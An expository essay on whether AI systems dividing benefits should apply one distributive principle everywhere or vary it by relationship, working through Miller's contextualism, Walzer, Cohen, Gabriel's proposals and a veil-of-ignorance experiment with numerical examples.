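# Should AI systems apply one principle of distributive justice everywhere, or vary it with the relationship between the people involved?

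## The question and the ideas it needs

Distributive justice concerns how people share out benefits and burdens, such as income, housing, medical treatment and tax. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Justice*, the political theorist David Miller distinguishes it from corrective justice, which concerns a wrongdoer's duty to make good a victim's loss. Distributive justice involves a distributor, several people with claims, and a criterion for settling those claims. Aristotle's example was a shortage of flutes, which he thought should go to the best players. A distributive principle is a rule that states such a criterion. Philosophers still disagree about which principles are right, and the disagreement now matters in practice because people let AI systems make some of these decisions or ask them for advice. Should an AI system apply one distributive principle everywhere, or should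 the principle depend on how the people involved are related?

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant how three people should fairly divide the $9,000 they raised from a sale they organised together. The first did 60 per cent of the work, the second 30 per cent and the third 10 per cent. The third also needs medical treatment that costs $5,000 and has no other way to pay for it. The user does not say how the three know one another. They might be siblings who cleared their late parents' house, business partners, or residents of the same town who met through the sale.

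An equal division gives each of them $3,000. A division by work gives them $5,400, $2,700 and $900. If need comes first, the third person gets $5,000 for the treatment, and the other $4,000 must be divided on some other basis. If it is split equally, the third person gets about $6,333 in total and the others get about $1,333 each. The third person's share can therefore range from $900 to $6,333 on the same facts. Many people will find that their preferred figure changes as they picture the three as siblings, then partners, then townspeople, and the dispute is largely about what to conclude from that change.

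The dispute is about one part of a distributive principle, the rule for how to share a benefit or burden. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, separates this rule from the measure, which is the type of benefit or burden to be shared. Philosophers have argued at length about the measure, including whether to count people's resources or what people are able to do with them. In the example, the measure is money, and the assistant lacks a rule for sharing it.

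### Need, desert and equality

A need, as the term is used here, is something a person must have to avoid harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Gillian Brock and David Miller contrast these needs with instrumental ones. An arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. Some philosophers, including Brian Barry, doubt that the contrast is fundamental, because every claim of need seems to refer to some further end, such as health, and the moral reason to meet the need then comes from that end.

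People ordinarily seem to treat needs as special. Miller's 2020 essay *Needs-Based Justice* describes an experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which people divided grapefruit and avocados between two recipients. In one version the fruits gave the recipients different amounts of vitamins, and in the other different amounts of pleasure, with the same numbers in both. With vitamins, respondents overwhelmingly chose the division that left the two equally nourished. With pleasure, the most popular choice was the division that produced the most total pleasure, although it gave one recipient twice as much as the other.

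Even so, "according to need" does not fully specify how to divide money. If there is not enough to meet everyone's needs, one could help the worst-off first, give in proportion to need, or meet as many needs as possible. Miller concludes that no single version of the principle matches what people think is fair in every case. If money is left over once everyone has enough, as in the $9,000 example, the principle does not say how to divide the rest.

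The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes desert as a three-part relation, "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is what the person deserves, and B, the desert base, is some fact about the person. The choice of B can matter as much as the choice of desert over need. For gains that people produce together, *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) lists three possible bases, which are what each person contributed, how much effort each made, and what costs each bore. The percentages in the example roughly record effort. If the second person found the buyer who paid most of the $9,000, dividing by contribution would give a different result. A standing objection to using contribution is that it depends on talent, which nobody earns.

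Equality, as a distributive principle, means equal shares. This differs from applying the same rule to everyone, which every principle of justice requires and which often produces unequal shares. A rule of need, for example, gives more to the needier person even when it is applied impartially. Miller, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two situations in which equal shares are the default. In the first, a group comes across a pot of gold to which no member has a special claim. In the second, people probably have unequal claims, but the distributor cannot measure them, as when someone without medical training has to share a malaria drug among several patients. A more ambitious argument for equality is that equal shares express equal respect even where people differ in relevant ways, as when each citizen has one vote although some judge political questions much better than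 others.

Kuppler and colleagues show how much the principles differ in practice, using the example of an employment agency that has too few places on its support programmes. Under equality, the agency ensures that all jobseekers eventually receive the same service. Under desert, it might favour those who have contributed most to public welfare. Under need, it concentrates on jobseekers whose resources fall below a threshold.

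### Universalism and contextualism

Miller (2002), in *Two ways to think about justice*, names the two main positions. Universalists hold that the same basic principles of justice apply wherever a question of justice arises. Contextualists hold that different principles apply in different contexts, and that no master principle underlies them. Miller is a contextualist. Very roughly, he would have the siblings divide things according to need, the business partners according to desert, and people who share only their citizenship equally.

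In *Justice in context*, a critical study from 2012, Buckley reports Miller's formula for contextualism: for a given context C there is a principle P, and it is "always right" to share out the benefits and burdens at stake in C as P directs. P binds everyone in context C, whether or not they like it. The view is contextualist because it treats the pairings of context and principle as equally fundamental, so that nobody can derive them from one deeper principle. Miller allows, in his 2013 essay collection *Justice for Earthlings*, that some principles may hold wherever human beings interact. His example is respect for human rights, by which he means a duty not to violate them. He thinks that how far a person must go to supply others with what their rights call for does depend on the relationship.

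One difficulty for the contextualist is explaining why such different principles all count as principles of justice. Hume thought that justice had no place in close families, because their members care so much for one another that they have no reason to press claims. If he was right, siblings who give most of the money to the sick one are acting from love, and a theory of justice should not apply to them. But people who love each other still have to divide things. Brock and Miller note that even philosophers who rank care above justice expect a caring parent to pay equal attention to each child's needs. The case of three siblings dividing one sum of money looks similar.

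Contextualism is the claim that the principle itself varies. People on both sides tend to confuse it with two other claims: that the principle's application varies, and that people's beliefs about the principle vary.

A universalist can accept that applications vary. Someone who believes that need should come first in every division will give the third person $5,000 for treatment in a country where patients pay, and nothing extra where treatment is free. She may even want to know how the three are related, because business partners are likely to have agreed on shares beforehand and she may think that people should keep agreements. The relationship is then evidence about a fact that her principle treats as relevant. It is therefore often hard to tell from a single verdict which theory someone holds. Buckley illustrates contextualism with kidney transplants, where "first come, first served"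 makes little sense if the operation's success depends on a biological match. But a universalist could say that one principle, perhaps to do the most medical good, explains why queueing suits some goods but not kidneys. To show that the principle itself has changed, a contextualist needs cases in which only the relationship differs, which is why the example holds needs, efforts, agreements and everything else fixed.

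Surveys and experiments can show how people's beliefs about justice vary, but not which principle is correct, since people can be wrong. Miller still gives this variation a good deal of weight. In his 2002 paper, he argues that universalists cannot explain why ordinary judgements about justice are so diverse. In his 2020 essay, he adds that a theory meant to guide people must connect with beliefs they already hold, and that philosophers' own intuitions are an unrepresentative sample. He cites figures for the United States in 1999, when 18 per cent of the public but 80 per cent of philosophers called themselves liberal. This seems a fair reason to consult popular opinion before building a theory, though a universalist may still answer that opinion is confused, or that people are applying one principle to circumstances they see differently. Miller considers several replies open to universalists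 and rejects them. An AI company that surveys its users and trains a model to reproduce their answers has learned what those users believe, but it needs a further argument to claim that the model divides things justly.

### Relationships and communities

The idea that justice varies is ambiguous in a second way. A principle is relationship-relative if it varies with how the parties are related, as family members, colleagues or fellow citizens, whatever their culture, and community-relative if it varies with what a particular community believes or practises.

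*Justice for Earthlings* mainly defends principles of justice that vary with the relationship between the people involved. Miller writes that justice between friends differs from justice between strangers, and justice in families from justice in businesses. Culture, by contrast, hardly matters at the level of general principle on his reading of the empirical research, though it does affect how people interpret the context in which they have to decide.

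*Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics* (2018) clearly states the community-relative view. On this view, standards of justice should be rooted in the society they govern, and different societies neither would nor ought to accept the same ones. For example, justice may require the separation of church and state in one society but not in another. This is a claim about what standards societies ought to accept, as well as what people happen to believe. Michael Walzer holds a related view in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argues that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the members of a society, so medical care and public honours may each follow their own rule, and another society may understand both goods differently.

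A theorist can accept that principles of justice vary by relationship without accepting that they vary by community, or the reverse. Miller, at least in his general statements, accepts variation by relationship and leaves little room for variation by community. If one community believed in equal shares at home, at work and in politics, and another believed in desert in all three, a theorist who thought each community right about its own affairs would accept variation by community and deny variation by relationship.

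A common complaint against contextualism is that it reduces to conventionalism, the view that local conventions determine what is just. Miller rejects the charge in his 2002 paper. Buckley thinks it does apply to Walzer, because principles drawn from a society's own values cannot be used to test that society's practices independently. He also points out that Miller sometimes cites Walzer as a fellow contextualist. The complaint is much weaker against the view that siblings everywhere should share by need, since someone who holds that view can condemn a community where siblings do not.

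In practice the two kinds of variation can be hard to tell apart. Suppose adult siblings in one place pool their money, while those in another keep track of what they owe each other, much as business partners do. An assistant that followed relationship-relative principles might recommend different divisions in the two places because the relationships differ, even though it used the same rule in both to match principles to relationships. Suppose instead that siblings are equally close in two communities, but one community believes the eldest should take a double share. An assistant that gave the eldest a double share there only because the community believes this would be following a community-relative principle.

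### What an AI system does in a division

An AI system can have three roles in a division. It may allocate, so that its output determines who gets what. It may advise a person who allocates. Or it may act for one of the parties, as when one of the business partners tells a software agent to negotiate her share of the $9,000.

Whether an AI system allocates or advises depends more on the people around it than on the system itself. Kuppler and colleagues (2021) described public agencies experimenting with automated allocation of support to jobseekers. They distinguish a prediction task, such as estimating whether someone will still be unemployed in six months, from a decision task, choosing the rule that turns such estimates into places on a programme. The system allocates if the rule replaces the official or he must follow its output, and it advises if he can set the output aside. In either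 role, the agency must still choose a principle for using the predictions. It could give most help to those with the worst prospects, or ignore the estimates and serve everybody alike.

People don't expect a negotiator who acts for one party to open with the division an impartial judge would choose. She still has duties of justice, such as not deceiving or defrauding the other side, but philosophers disagree about whether she has wider ones. Miller's Stanford entry on justice describes the disagreement between John Rawls and G. A. Cohen over high wages. Rawls applied his distributive principles to a society's basic institutions and left individuals free to bargain within the rules. Cohen replied that people who accept those principles should also hold back in their own bargaining. On Rawls's view, a software agent that negotiates a surgeon's salary may press for as much as the law allows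 and leave distribution to the tax system, but on Cohen's view it may not. So a system that ought to divide by need when it advises a family might have no duty to propose such a division when it represents one member.

People who divide things usually do so in a known role. A local government officer who assigns public housing, for example, has a duty to give it to those in greatest need, and that duty comes with the job. A general-purpose AI assistant has no such fixed role. The same model may help a mother with an inheritance, a manager with a bonus pool and a council clerk with a grant, in different countries and within the same minute. Its developers trained it once, so the way it divides things when nobody specifies a principle will tend to carry over to all of these cases. A mistaken default could therefore mislead people in all of them, whereas an accountant who always recommends equal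 shares can mislead only his own clients.

Alignment means making an AI system act on the goals, values or principles it should act on. Aligning a system that divides things, or helps people divide them, requires some answer to the dispute between universalists and contextualists, because training will make the system favor some ways of dividing things whether or not anyone chose them. Those who propose a single standard for AI want that choice to be explicit and the same wherever the system is used. A contextualist would want the system to find out the relationship between the people involved before it applies a principle.

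Miller's two default cases give only limited support to equal shares as a safe habit for a system that lacks information. Equal shares are right where nobody has a special claim, or where the distributor has no reliable way to measure the claims. In the $9,000 example, the assistant knows about the work and the medical bill but not how the three people are related, and it can usually find that out by asking.

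## How contextualist theories match principles to relationships

A contextualist has to say which principle applies in which context, and why. Miller (2001), in *Principles of Social Justice*, argues that each principle suits a different form of human association. The three forms he identifies are solidaristic community, instrumental association and citizenship.

A solidaristic community is a group whose members share an identity and care about one another's welfare. The family is the clearest case, although Miller counts nations too. The principle for such a community is distribution according to need. Members expect to look after one another, so one member's hardship gives the others a reason to help, and they don't do it to get something in return.

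An instrumental association is a group of people who cooperate because each can pursue their own ends better that way. In *Justice for Earthlings*, Miller gives the example of employees in a modern firm, who work for a salary and a career and can leave for a better job without anyone calling them disloyal. The principle here is desert, which he measures by each person's contribution to the firm's output. It fits this relationship because the employees matter to one another mainly for what they contribute.

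All full members of a political community are citizens, a status that carries rights and duties. The principle of justice among citizens is equality, because a citizen with fewer rights than the rest would be a lesser member. Miller thinks that societies can reasonably disagree about how far citizens' rights extend, but that justice always requires them to treat citizens equally.

The same activity can fall under different principles if people organise it differently. Miller points out that a workplace could be a community whose members expect to stay for good and see themselves as one team. He thinks desert would matter less there, any special reward might be symbolic, and equality and need would matter more. Justice could therefore require two factories that make the same product to pay their workers on different principles.

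### Dividing 900 units

In the $9,000 example, the principle of need left some of the money unassigned. That doesn't happen in the next example, where Ana, Ben and Cleo have 900 units of money to divide. Ana contributed half of the value, Ben a third and Cleo a sixth. Meeting their unmet needs would cost 150, 250 and 500 units respectively, which adds up to 900.

| Relationship | Principle | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
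|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siblings (solidaristic community) | Need | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Business partners (instrumental association) | Desert | 450 | 300 | 150 |
| Fellow citizens (citizenship) | Equality | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Ana gets three times as much among partners as among siblings, while Cleo gets 500 among siblings and only 150 among partners. Division by desert gives Cleo 350 units less than she needs and Ana 300 more. Equal division leaves Cleo 200 short. Ben gets 300 under both desert and equality, so someone who saw only his share could not tell which of the two principles the group had used.

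The citizenship row is harder to construct than the other two. If three strangers produce something together, each for their own gain, they have formed an instrumental association, and desert applies under the scheme. Citizenship is the relevant relationship only if they receive the money as citizens. For example, their town might return a surplus to residents, who paid taxes in the proportions one half, one third and one sixth. But "contribution" then means tax paid, so the cases differ in more than the relationship. Comparing siblings with business partners isolates the relationship better, because both groups could do the same work and sell the same thing.

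### What the theory claims

Miller writes a contextualist theory as a list that pairs each context (C) with its principle (P), "In C1, P1, in C2, P2" and so on. He intends each pairing to hold in every country and every period. In his view, a society that contains solidaristic communities but distributes goods within them by desert is unjust, even if all its members approve.

Justice may still require different things overall in two societies, because they may contain different relationships. Pascal found it strange that justice should change when a traveller crosses the Pyrenees. Miller's contextualist would first ask whether the French and the Spanish really disagree about justice, and then look for differences in context that might explain the apparent disagreement.

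Miller holds that the fit between a context and its principle, such as need among siblings or desert among business partners, is primitive, meaning that no more basic principle explains it. He thinks one can still argue for the fit. If someone cannot see why scarce educational places should go to applicants on merit rather than need, one can tell her more about what an educational place involves and which qualities count as merit, or compare the case with others where she has a firmer view. If she still does not see it, he thinks there is nothing more to say.

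The reasons for the three pairings are explanations of this limited kind. Saying that siblings expect to look after one another describes their relationship more fully. Adding a general premise, such as that people should always divide things in whatever way keeps their relationships healthy, would turn the explanation into a derivation. But that premise would cover families, firms and states alike, with need, desert and equality as three ways of satisfying it, so a contextualist who relied on it would have become a universalist.

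Contextualism depends on broad agreement about which contexts call for which principles, and Miller accepts that it would collapse without it. If someone understands what siblings are but thinks they should always share equally, Miller can only remind her of similar cases in which she favours need. Universalists also leave something unexplained, but a universalist with one basic principle leaves one claim unexplained, while the contextualist leaves at least three. Miller does not consider this a weakness, because he sees no reason why a theory of justice should be much simpler than the practices it describes.

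### Walzer and the meaning of goods

Walzer is a contextualist who defines contexts by the social meanings of goods rather than by relationships. These meanings are a society's shared understanding of "what the goods are and what they are for" (Walzer, quoted in Buckley). So each good has its own sphere, with its own principle of distribution.

Suppose the 900 units are doses of medicine, in a society that understands medicine as something for the sick. Walzer would have Ana, Ben and Cleo divide the doses by need, whether they are siblings or business partners. If the units were prize money, and the society understood prizes as rewards for achievement, he would have them divide the money by desert in either case. Under Miller's scheme, taken strictly, siblings would divide both goods by need and business partners would divide both by desert.

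Miller sometimes applies this scheme less strictly. In a 2007 statement quoted by Baderin, Busen and colleagues (2018) in *Who cares what the people think?*, a critical exchange with him, he makes the principle depend on what people are distributing, who distributes it and among whom, and "especially" on the relationship between the recipients. In one of his examples, a hospital administrator in a public health system should admit patients mainly by medical need. This fits Walzer's approach at least as well as Miller's, since the patients are fellow citizens and Miller's scheme pairs citizenship with equality. He could reply that a nation is also a solidaristic community, or that treating citizens equally means giving equal weight to their medical needs, but either reply adds something to the scheme.

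Social meanings belong to particular societies, so Walzer's view is relative to the community. As Buckley explains, Walzer sees the social critic as an interpreter who asks whether a society's institutions live up to its own ideals, and who usually needs to have grown up there to do this well. Miller thinks Walzer can be more critical than that. He cites Walzer's condemnation of ancient Athens for excluding resident foreigners from citizenship. Walzer argues that citizenship should go equally to everyone who lives permanently in the political community. The Athenians thought their narrower rule was justified, so it is hard to see how his condemnation could rest only on what citizenship meant to them. If it rests on something else, social meanings do not determine the principle by themselves.

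### The case against universalism

Miller's argument against universalism starts from Rawls's test of reflective equilibrium. Under this test, a theory of justice should systematise the judgements that people make confidently and without obvious bias, although they may give up some of those judgements after reflection. Miller argues that two kinds of diversity make this test hard for universalist theories to pass.

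Philosophers have defined justice in terms of rights, desert and equality, and they show no sign of converging. Scientists also have rival theories, but they know in principle how to decide between them. Ordinary judgements about justice vary too. People say that jobs should go to those who merit them, medical care to those who need it and an equal vote to everyone, and they would be horrified by a proposal to allocate medical care by merit. A universalist who weighs several principles against one another in every case does not capture this, because people seem to use different principles in different cases. Miller argues that each universalist theory takes one part of everyday thinking about justice and wrongly extends it to the rest.

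A universalist might answer that all these judgements derive from one principle. Utilitarians such as Mill and Sidgwick, for example, treated the ordinary rules of justice as guides to the greatest happiness. Miller doubts that anyone can explain why one principle should produce such different distributions in different circumstances. That doubt seems premature, because a utilitarian could say that business partners would work less without a reward for contribution, while siblings work for one another anyway, so the siblings' money can go where it relieves most hardship. His stronger objection is that "Don't tell lies" and "Fill in your tax return accurately" are both plainly instances of honesty, but need, desert and equality seem to draw their force from different sources. If Ana's partners gave her 150 units instead of 450, she would complain that they had cheated her, whatever the effect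 on next year's output.

Other universalists narrow the meaning of justice. A libertarian may hold that justice consists only in respecting people's rights, and that helping the needy is morally good but not a matter of justice. Miller finds this arbitrary, since ordinary speakers call it unjust to leave people without what they need just as confidently as they call it unjust to violate rights. The siblings also still have to decide how much Cleo gets, whatever they call their reason. The label does affect what others may force them to do, because Miller thinks people may generally be compelled to act justly but not to act from humanity alone.

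Rawls limited his theory in a different way, applying it only to a society's basic structure, the main institutions that shape people's prospects in life. Universities and churches could follow other principles. Miller regards this as a large concession to contextualism, but he doubts that principles change at that boundary, because people judge both a small team's pay and incomes across a whole society by desert. This also complicates Miller's own scheme, since the earners are fellow citizens. He has to say that in the economy they relate to one another as members of an instrumental association.

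If her other arguments fail, a universalist can insist that her principle is correct and public opinion is mistaken. Miller calls this little more than a strong statement of personal conviction, because a rival could make the same claim for a different principle.

The argument from diverse theories is weaker than the argument from diverse judgements. Contextualists such as Miller and Walzer disagree with each other, so contextualism may explain why philosophers disagree but does not end the disagreement. The argument from judgements depends on whether people match principles to contexts, which surveys can help to establish. Luke Ulas, writing in Baderin and colleagues, argues that the survey evidence is also consistent with people disagreeing about the basic principles of justice.

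Alice Baderin questions whether ordinary judgements rest on principles at all. She cites experiments in which people said that incest was wrong because it causes harm, but still called it wrong in a case where the researchers had ruled out any harm. They seem to have reached the verdict first and found a principle for it afterwards. If people do the same when they judge pay or medical care, the principles they cite are poor evidence of a hidden system that matches principles to contexts. Miller replies in the same exchange that the alternative is for philosophers to rely on their own judgement, which leaves their biases unchecked and does not explain why they disagree.

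T. M. Scanlon's theory is a more serious rival. He holds, roughly, that the right principles are those nobody could reasonably reject, and he allows that what people can reasonably reject may depend on social conditions and meanings. For example, siblings might be unable to reasonably reject distribution by need, and business partners might be unable to reasonably reject distribution by desert. Miller counts a theory like this as universalist only in its method, because the principles it yields may vary with context. But it also undermines his claim that the fit between principles and relationships is primitive, since one could accept all three of his pairings and still explain them by one procedure that applies everywhere.

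### Whether the principles are all principles of justice

Miller uses an idea from Wittgenstein to explain why need, desert and equality can all count as principles of justice even if they have no common source. Wittgenstein pointed out that no single feature makes something a game. Many games have winners, many involve teams and many are played for fun, and these overlapping features are enough to group them under one concept. Principles of justice overlap in a similar way. They are often about how to distribute goods, they often impose obligations, and people often contrast them with arbitrary allocation.

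Some rules that few would call principles of justice also have these features. A company's rule for assigning sales territories to maximise profit, for example, distributes something among people, obliges staff to comply and is not arbitrary. Wittgenstein's point holds without a list of features that excludes every such case, because it requires only that competent speakers use the word "unjust" for unmet need, unrewarded contribution and unequal citizenship, and they do.

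### Whether the principles are only conventions

Miller gives more attention to the objection that contextualism reduces to conventionalism. Societies decide how to organise work, politics and family life. If these arrangements determine which principles apply, a society seems to choose what justice means for it, and nobody can use justice to criticise the arrangements.

He replies that societies cannot shape their practices however they like and remain just. One society may give its highest honours to soldiers and another to poets, and neither is unjust for that reason. But no society can justly reserve honours for people of one skin colour, because honours are just only if the recipients deserve them, and people deserve honours for what they have done. Defenders of such a system might rely on the false factual claim that only people of that colour are truly loyal. Even if members of one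 group were more loyal on average, that would not justify excluding every member of the others.

Miller says the same about societies that deny women citizenship. They usually do so because they wrongly believe that women lack some quality that citizens need, such as the capacity for detached political argument. He also considers a society that claims to have a different institution, "mitizenship", which is open only to men. In a note, he says that political membership of this kind would be unjust for the same reason as honours based on skin colour. Honours come under desert and political membership comes under equality, so the same reason applies in both contexts and looks like a universal principle that nobody may exclude people because of a trait they were born with. Miller can accept that, since he already allows that respect for basic human rights does not depend on context. But it means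 that his theory relies partly on a universal principle to avoid becoming conventionalist.

Kime (2009), in *Theories of Global Justice*, argues that Miller's relational approach lacks objectivity, tends towards conservatism and fails to support even a minimal conception of human rights. The worry about conservatism is strongest where the relationship itself is open to question. Pairing instrumental association with desert can justify paying a firm's workers by contribution, but it gives no reason to organise work as an instrumental association in the first place. Thomas Schramme, also writing in Baderin and colleagues, notes that Miller corrects public opinion by appeal to the "nature" of particular relationships. He thinks this is compatible with Miller's respect for public opinion, because citizens can debate what those relationships are. Public debate can change relationships, but Miller's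 three pairings give participants no guidance on which changes to make.

### Cohen on facts and principles

G. A. Cohen gave an argument that threatens any theory in which facts select principles, which Miller sets out and answers in *Justice for Earthlings*. Suppose someone defends the principle that we should keep our promises by pointing out that people can pursue their projects successfully only if others keep their promises to them. Cohen asks why this fact supports the principle. The obvious answer is a further principle, that we should help people to pursue their projects, which does not depend on the fact about promises. If that principle depends on another fact, the same question arises again. Cohen concludes that the chain must end in a principle that depends on no facts.

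A contextualist thinks the fact that Ana, Ben and Cleo are siblings supports dividing the 900 units by need. If Cohen is right, some further principle explains why it does, and some further principle explains why a business partnership supports dividing by desert. If both explanations end in the same principle, the fit between relationship and principle is not fundamental, and contextualism is false.

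Miller replies that Cohen defines support too narrowly. Cohen assumes that a fact can support a principle only as part of a deductive argument, which needs another principle as a premise. But a fact can also support a claim by being a condition of it. Being a woman is a condition of entering the women's marathon, though it does not guarantee entry. Similarly, he argues, the human capacity for self-conscious choice is a condition of the principle that people should be free. A cow cannot imagine being in another field, so a farmer who gives her no choice of fields does not deprive her of anything that matters morally. Pointing this out explains why the human capacity for choice matters, without appealing to a deeper principle about satisfying desires.

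Cohen could still propose a deeper principle, that any creature capable of self-conscious choice ought to be free. Miller answers that this merely restates the link between the fact and the principle. He says Cohen's thesis is trivial if statements of the form "if F, then P" count as independent of facts. He notes that Cohen does count at least one such statement as independent of facts, namely that if a being is liable to pain, you ought not to cause it pain.

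This reply gives the contextualist only part of what the theory needs. A condition of a principle is necessary for the principle to apply, but "in context C, distribute by P" means that the relationship is enough to make P the right principle. Miller makes a similar point about Hume, who thought that people need rules of property because goods are scarce and generosity is limited. Those facts explain why people need some rules, but do not determine which ones. They also explain why Ana, Ben and Cleo need a principle for dividing 900 units, but do not determine whether Ana should get 150 or 450.

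A contextualist can answer Cohen more directly. "If people form a solidaristic community, they should distribute by need" does not depend on whether any such community exists, so it can stand at the end of Cohen's chain. So can the corresponding statements about instrumental association and citizenship. The most basic principles would then be independent of facts, as Cohen holds, but there would be several of them, one for each kind of relationship, as Miller holds. To refute contextualism, Cohen would have to show that a basic principle cannot be conditional or that a single principle lies behind all three, and his argument about facts and principles shows neither. Miller's complaint that such statements explain nothing does not count against this answer, because a contextualist who calls the fit primitive has already accepted that nothing deeper explains it.

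## How a single standard for AI would be justified

In a 2020 paper on AI and values, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, advised against trying to justify a single distributive principle for all AI systems by proving it true. He doubted that any known moral theory is wholly true, and he thought that someone who found the true one still could not convince everyone else by evidence and reason alone. People hold different but reasonable beliefs about value, so a company that built its own moral theory into a powerful system would impose it on those who disagree. Gabriel suggested looking for a fair way to choose principles, which people could then accept for different reasons.

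Miller asks what justice requires of Ana, Ben and Cleo. On Gabriel's approach, the justification has to show instead that a principle may fairly govern a system they share with people who see justice differently. Miller and Gabriel could both be right. Even if siblings should divide things by need, as Miller holds, it might be unfair for a developer to build that view into an assistant for families who reject it.

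Gabriel thought that letting each society's own principles of justice govern the AI systems used there could work only up to a point. A society may widely support practices that oppress people, and groups with decent but different moralities often come into conflict. Companies may also be unable to split a global technology neatly along national borders. He therefore proposed three ways to find principles that could win support across the world.

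### Human rights, the veil of ignorance and social choice

One way is to start from people's existing values and look for principles that most of them share. Gabriel thinks human rights are a good candidate, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all contain justifications for them. These rights would include protections such as freedom from violence, and perhaps access to basic goods such as food, shelter, health care and education. But they give little guidance on distribution. Rights not to be harmed are widely supported, but they don't settle most questions about who should get what. Rights to basic goods would guide an AI system more closely, but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals. If Cleo needs her 500 units for medical care, she may have a claim against her government, but it does not follow that her business partners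 must pay.

Agreement of this kind can also be more limited than it appears. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on five principles, one of them justice and fairness, but differed over what those words meant. People who agree that AI should be fair may disagree about whether fairness covers only how a system reaches decisions or also who gains and loses from them. Companies wrote the largest share of the documents, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America.

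Gabriel's second proposal uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their position in society or their moral beliefs, so they cannot choose in their own favour. Gabriel expects that they would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he expects them to value human control and to oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. A strong form of this opposition to large gaps would require AI to bring the greatest benefit to the least well-off. Applied globally, this means AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned.

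"Put the worst-off first" is a definite distributive principle, though Gabriel thinks that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose different principles for a personal assistant, a commercial service and a system used in public services. It is also narrower than Rawls's own theory. As *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out, Rawls required equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity as well as the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The principle is only the last of these requirements, applied to a piece of software.

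The third proposal is social choice, which combines individual views into a collective decision. An AI system could add up people's preferences continuously, or people could debate and vote on its main principles. The result can be as specific as the question people answer, but the method does not guarantee that it is just. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on the three divisions of their 900 units, each for the one that gives them the most. Need gives them 150, 250 and 500, desert gives 450, 300 and 150, and equality gives 300 each. Need loses two to one against either alternative, because only Cleo gains from it. Desert and equality tie, because Ana and Cleo vote opposite ways and Ben, who gets 300 either way, has no preference. People often vote on principle rather than self-interest, but then they need some view of justice before they vote. Gabriel also points to theorems by Kenneth Arrow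 and others, which show that every method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one breaks at least one mild condition of reasonableness.

### Testing the veil of ignorance

Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would protect the worst-off, while the economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would choose the largest total welfare. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee, Gabriel and colleagues (2023) tested which principle people choose for an AI assistant.

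The research consisted of five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four to harvest trees for a bonus of up to £1.50. The other three members were bots, although only study 4 told participants so. A random draw gave each member a field with many trees or few. The participant then chose which of two principles an AI assistant would follow when adding to members' harvests. Under "Collect as many trees as possible", it helped those with the densest fields, where harvesting was quickest. Under the other principle, it collected trees for "the players who are most disadvantaged at the start of the round". Participants behind the veil of ignorance chose before learning which field they had, while those in the control group already knew.

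| Study | Participants | Version of the task | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Description only | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Same, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Options named only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

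An odds ratio above 1 means the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the worst-off. The two large studies give the most reliable estimates, and in both the odds were a little more than twice as high behind the veil. Study 1's figure of 9.3 is unreliable because its interval is so wide.

To check whether people stood by their choices, the researchers also gave each participant a new field after the round and asked which principle they would choose next time. In study 2, among participants who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now lose by it, 66 per cent of the veil group kept to their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest total and would now lose by it, the figures were 29 and 33 per cent. So the veil made people more likely to stick with a choice to help the worst-off, but not more consistent in general. In studies 4 and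 5, the veil made no significant difference.

Weidinger and colleagues doubt that people protect the worst-off behind the veil only because they fear being the worst-off themselves. In study 1, on one statistical measure, mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5 per cent. However, participants explained their choices after making them and seeing the result, so someone who had helped the worst-off could easily describe that as fair, whatever her motive had been. Baderin raised the same worry about the principles people cite for their moral verdicts.

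Study 5 raises a different doubt, because the veil had no significant effect on participants' choices when they saw only charts of the outcomes and neutral labels. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people need to see a principle in words before they reason morally about it. But the words "most disadvantaged" may have steered participants, in which case the other four studies partly measured their response to that phrase.

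Participants could choose between only two principles, and at least the first four studies recruited only UK residents. The researchers recommend testing equal benefits and studying other countries. They also recommend trying mixed principles, because earlier experiments by Frohlich and colleagues found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total.

The larger limitation for the dispute with contextualists is that the relationship between participants never changed. Participants thought they were playing with strangers, or knew they were playing with bots, and nobody had earned a dense field, so there was almost nothing for desert to apply to. Miller, too, would expect something close to equality when people with no special claims share a windfall. To test contextualism, researchers could tell participants that the group is a family or a firm and hide only which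 member each of them will be.

### Who counts as the worst-off

Suppose people behind the veil do choose to put the worst-off first, and a developer trains an assistant to follow that principle everywhere. To divide the 900 units, the assistant still needs a way to tell who is worst off.

If an AI system judges how well off people are by the share each receives, it should make the smallest share as large as possible. That gives Ana, Ben and Cleo 300 units each, because any other division of the 900 units leaves somebody with less. If it judges by unmet need, it should make the largest unmet need as small as possible. Ana needs 150 units, Ben 250 and Cleo 500, so giving them those amounts meets every need, and any other division leaves somebody short.

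| Measure of position | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share received | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Unmet need | 150 | 250 | 500 |
| Share relative to contribution | 450 | 300 | 150 |

The last row counts as worst-off the person who receives least in proportion to what she contributed. Few people would call that a measure of how badly off someone is. Still, the table shows that "put the worst-off first" can yield the same three divisions that a contextualist assigns to fellow citizens, siblings and business partners, depending on how "worst-off" is measured.

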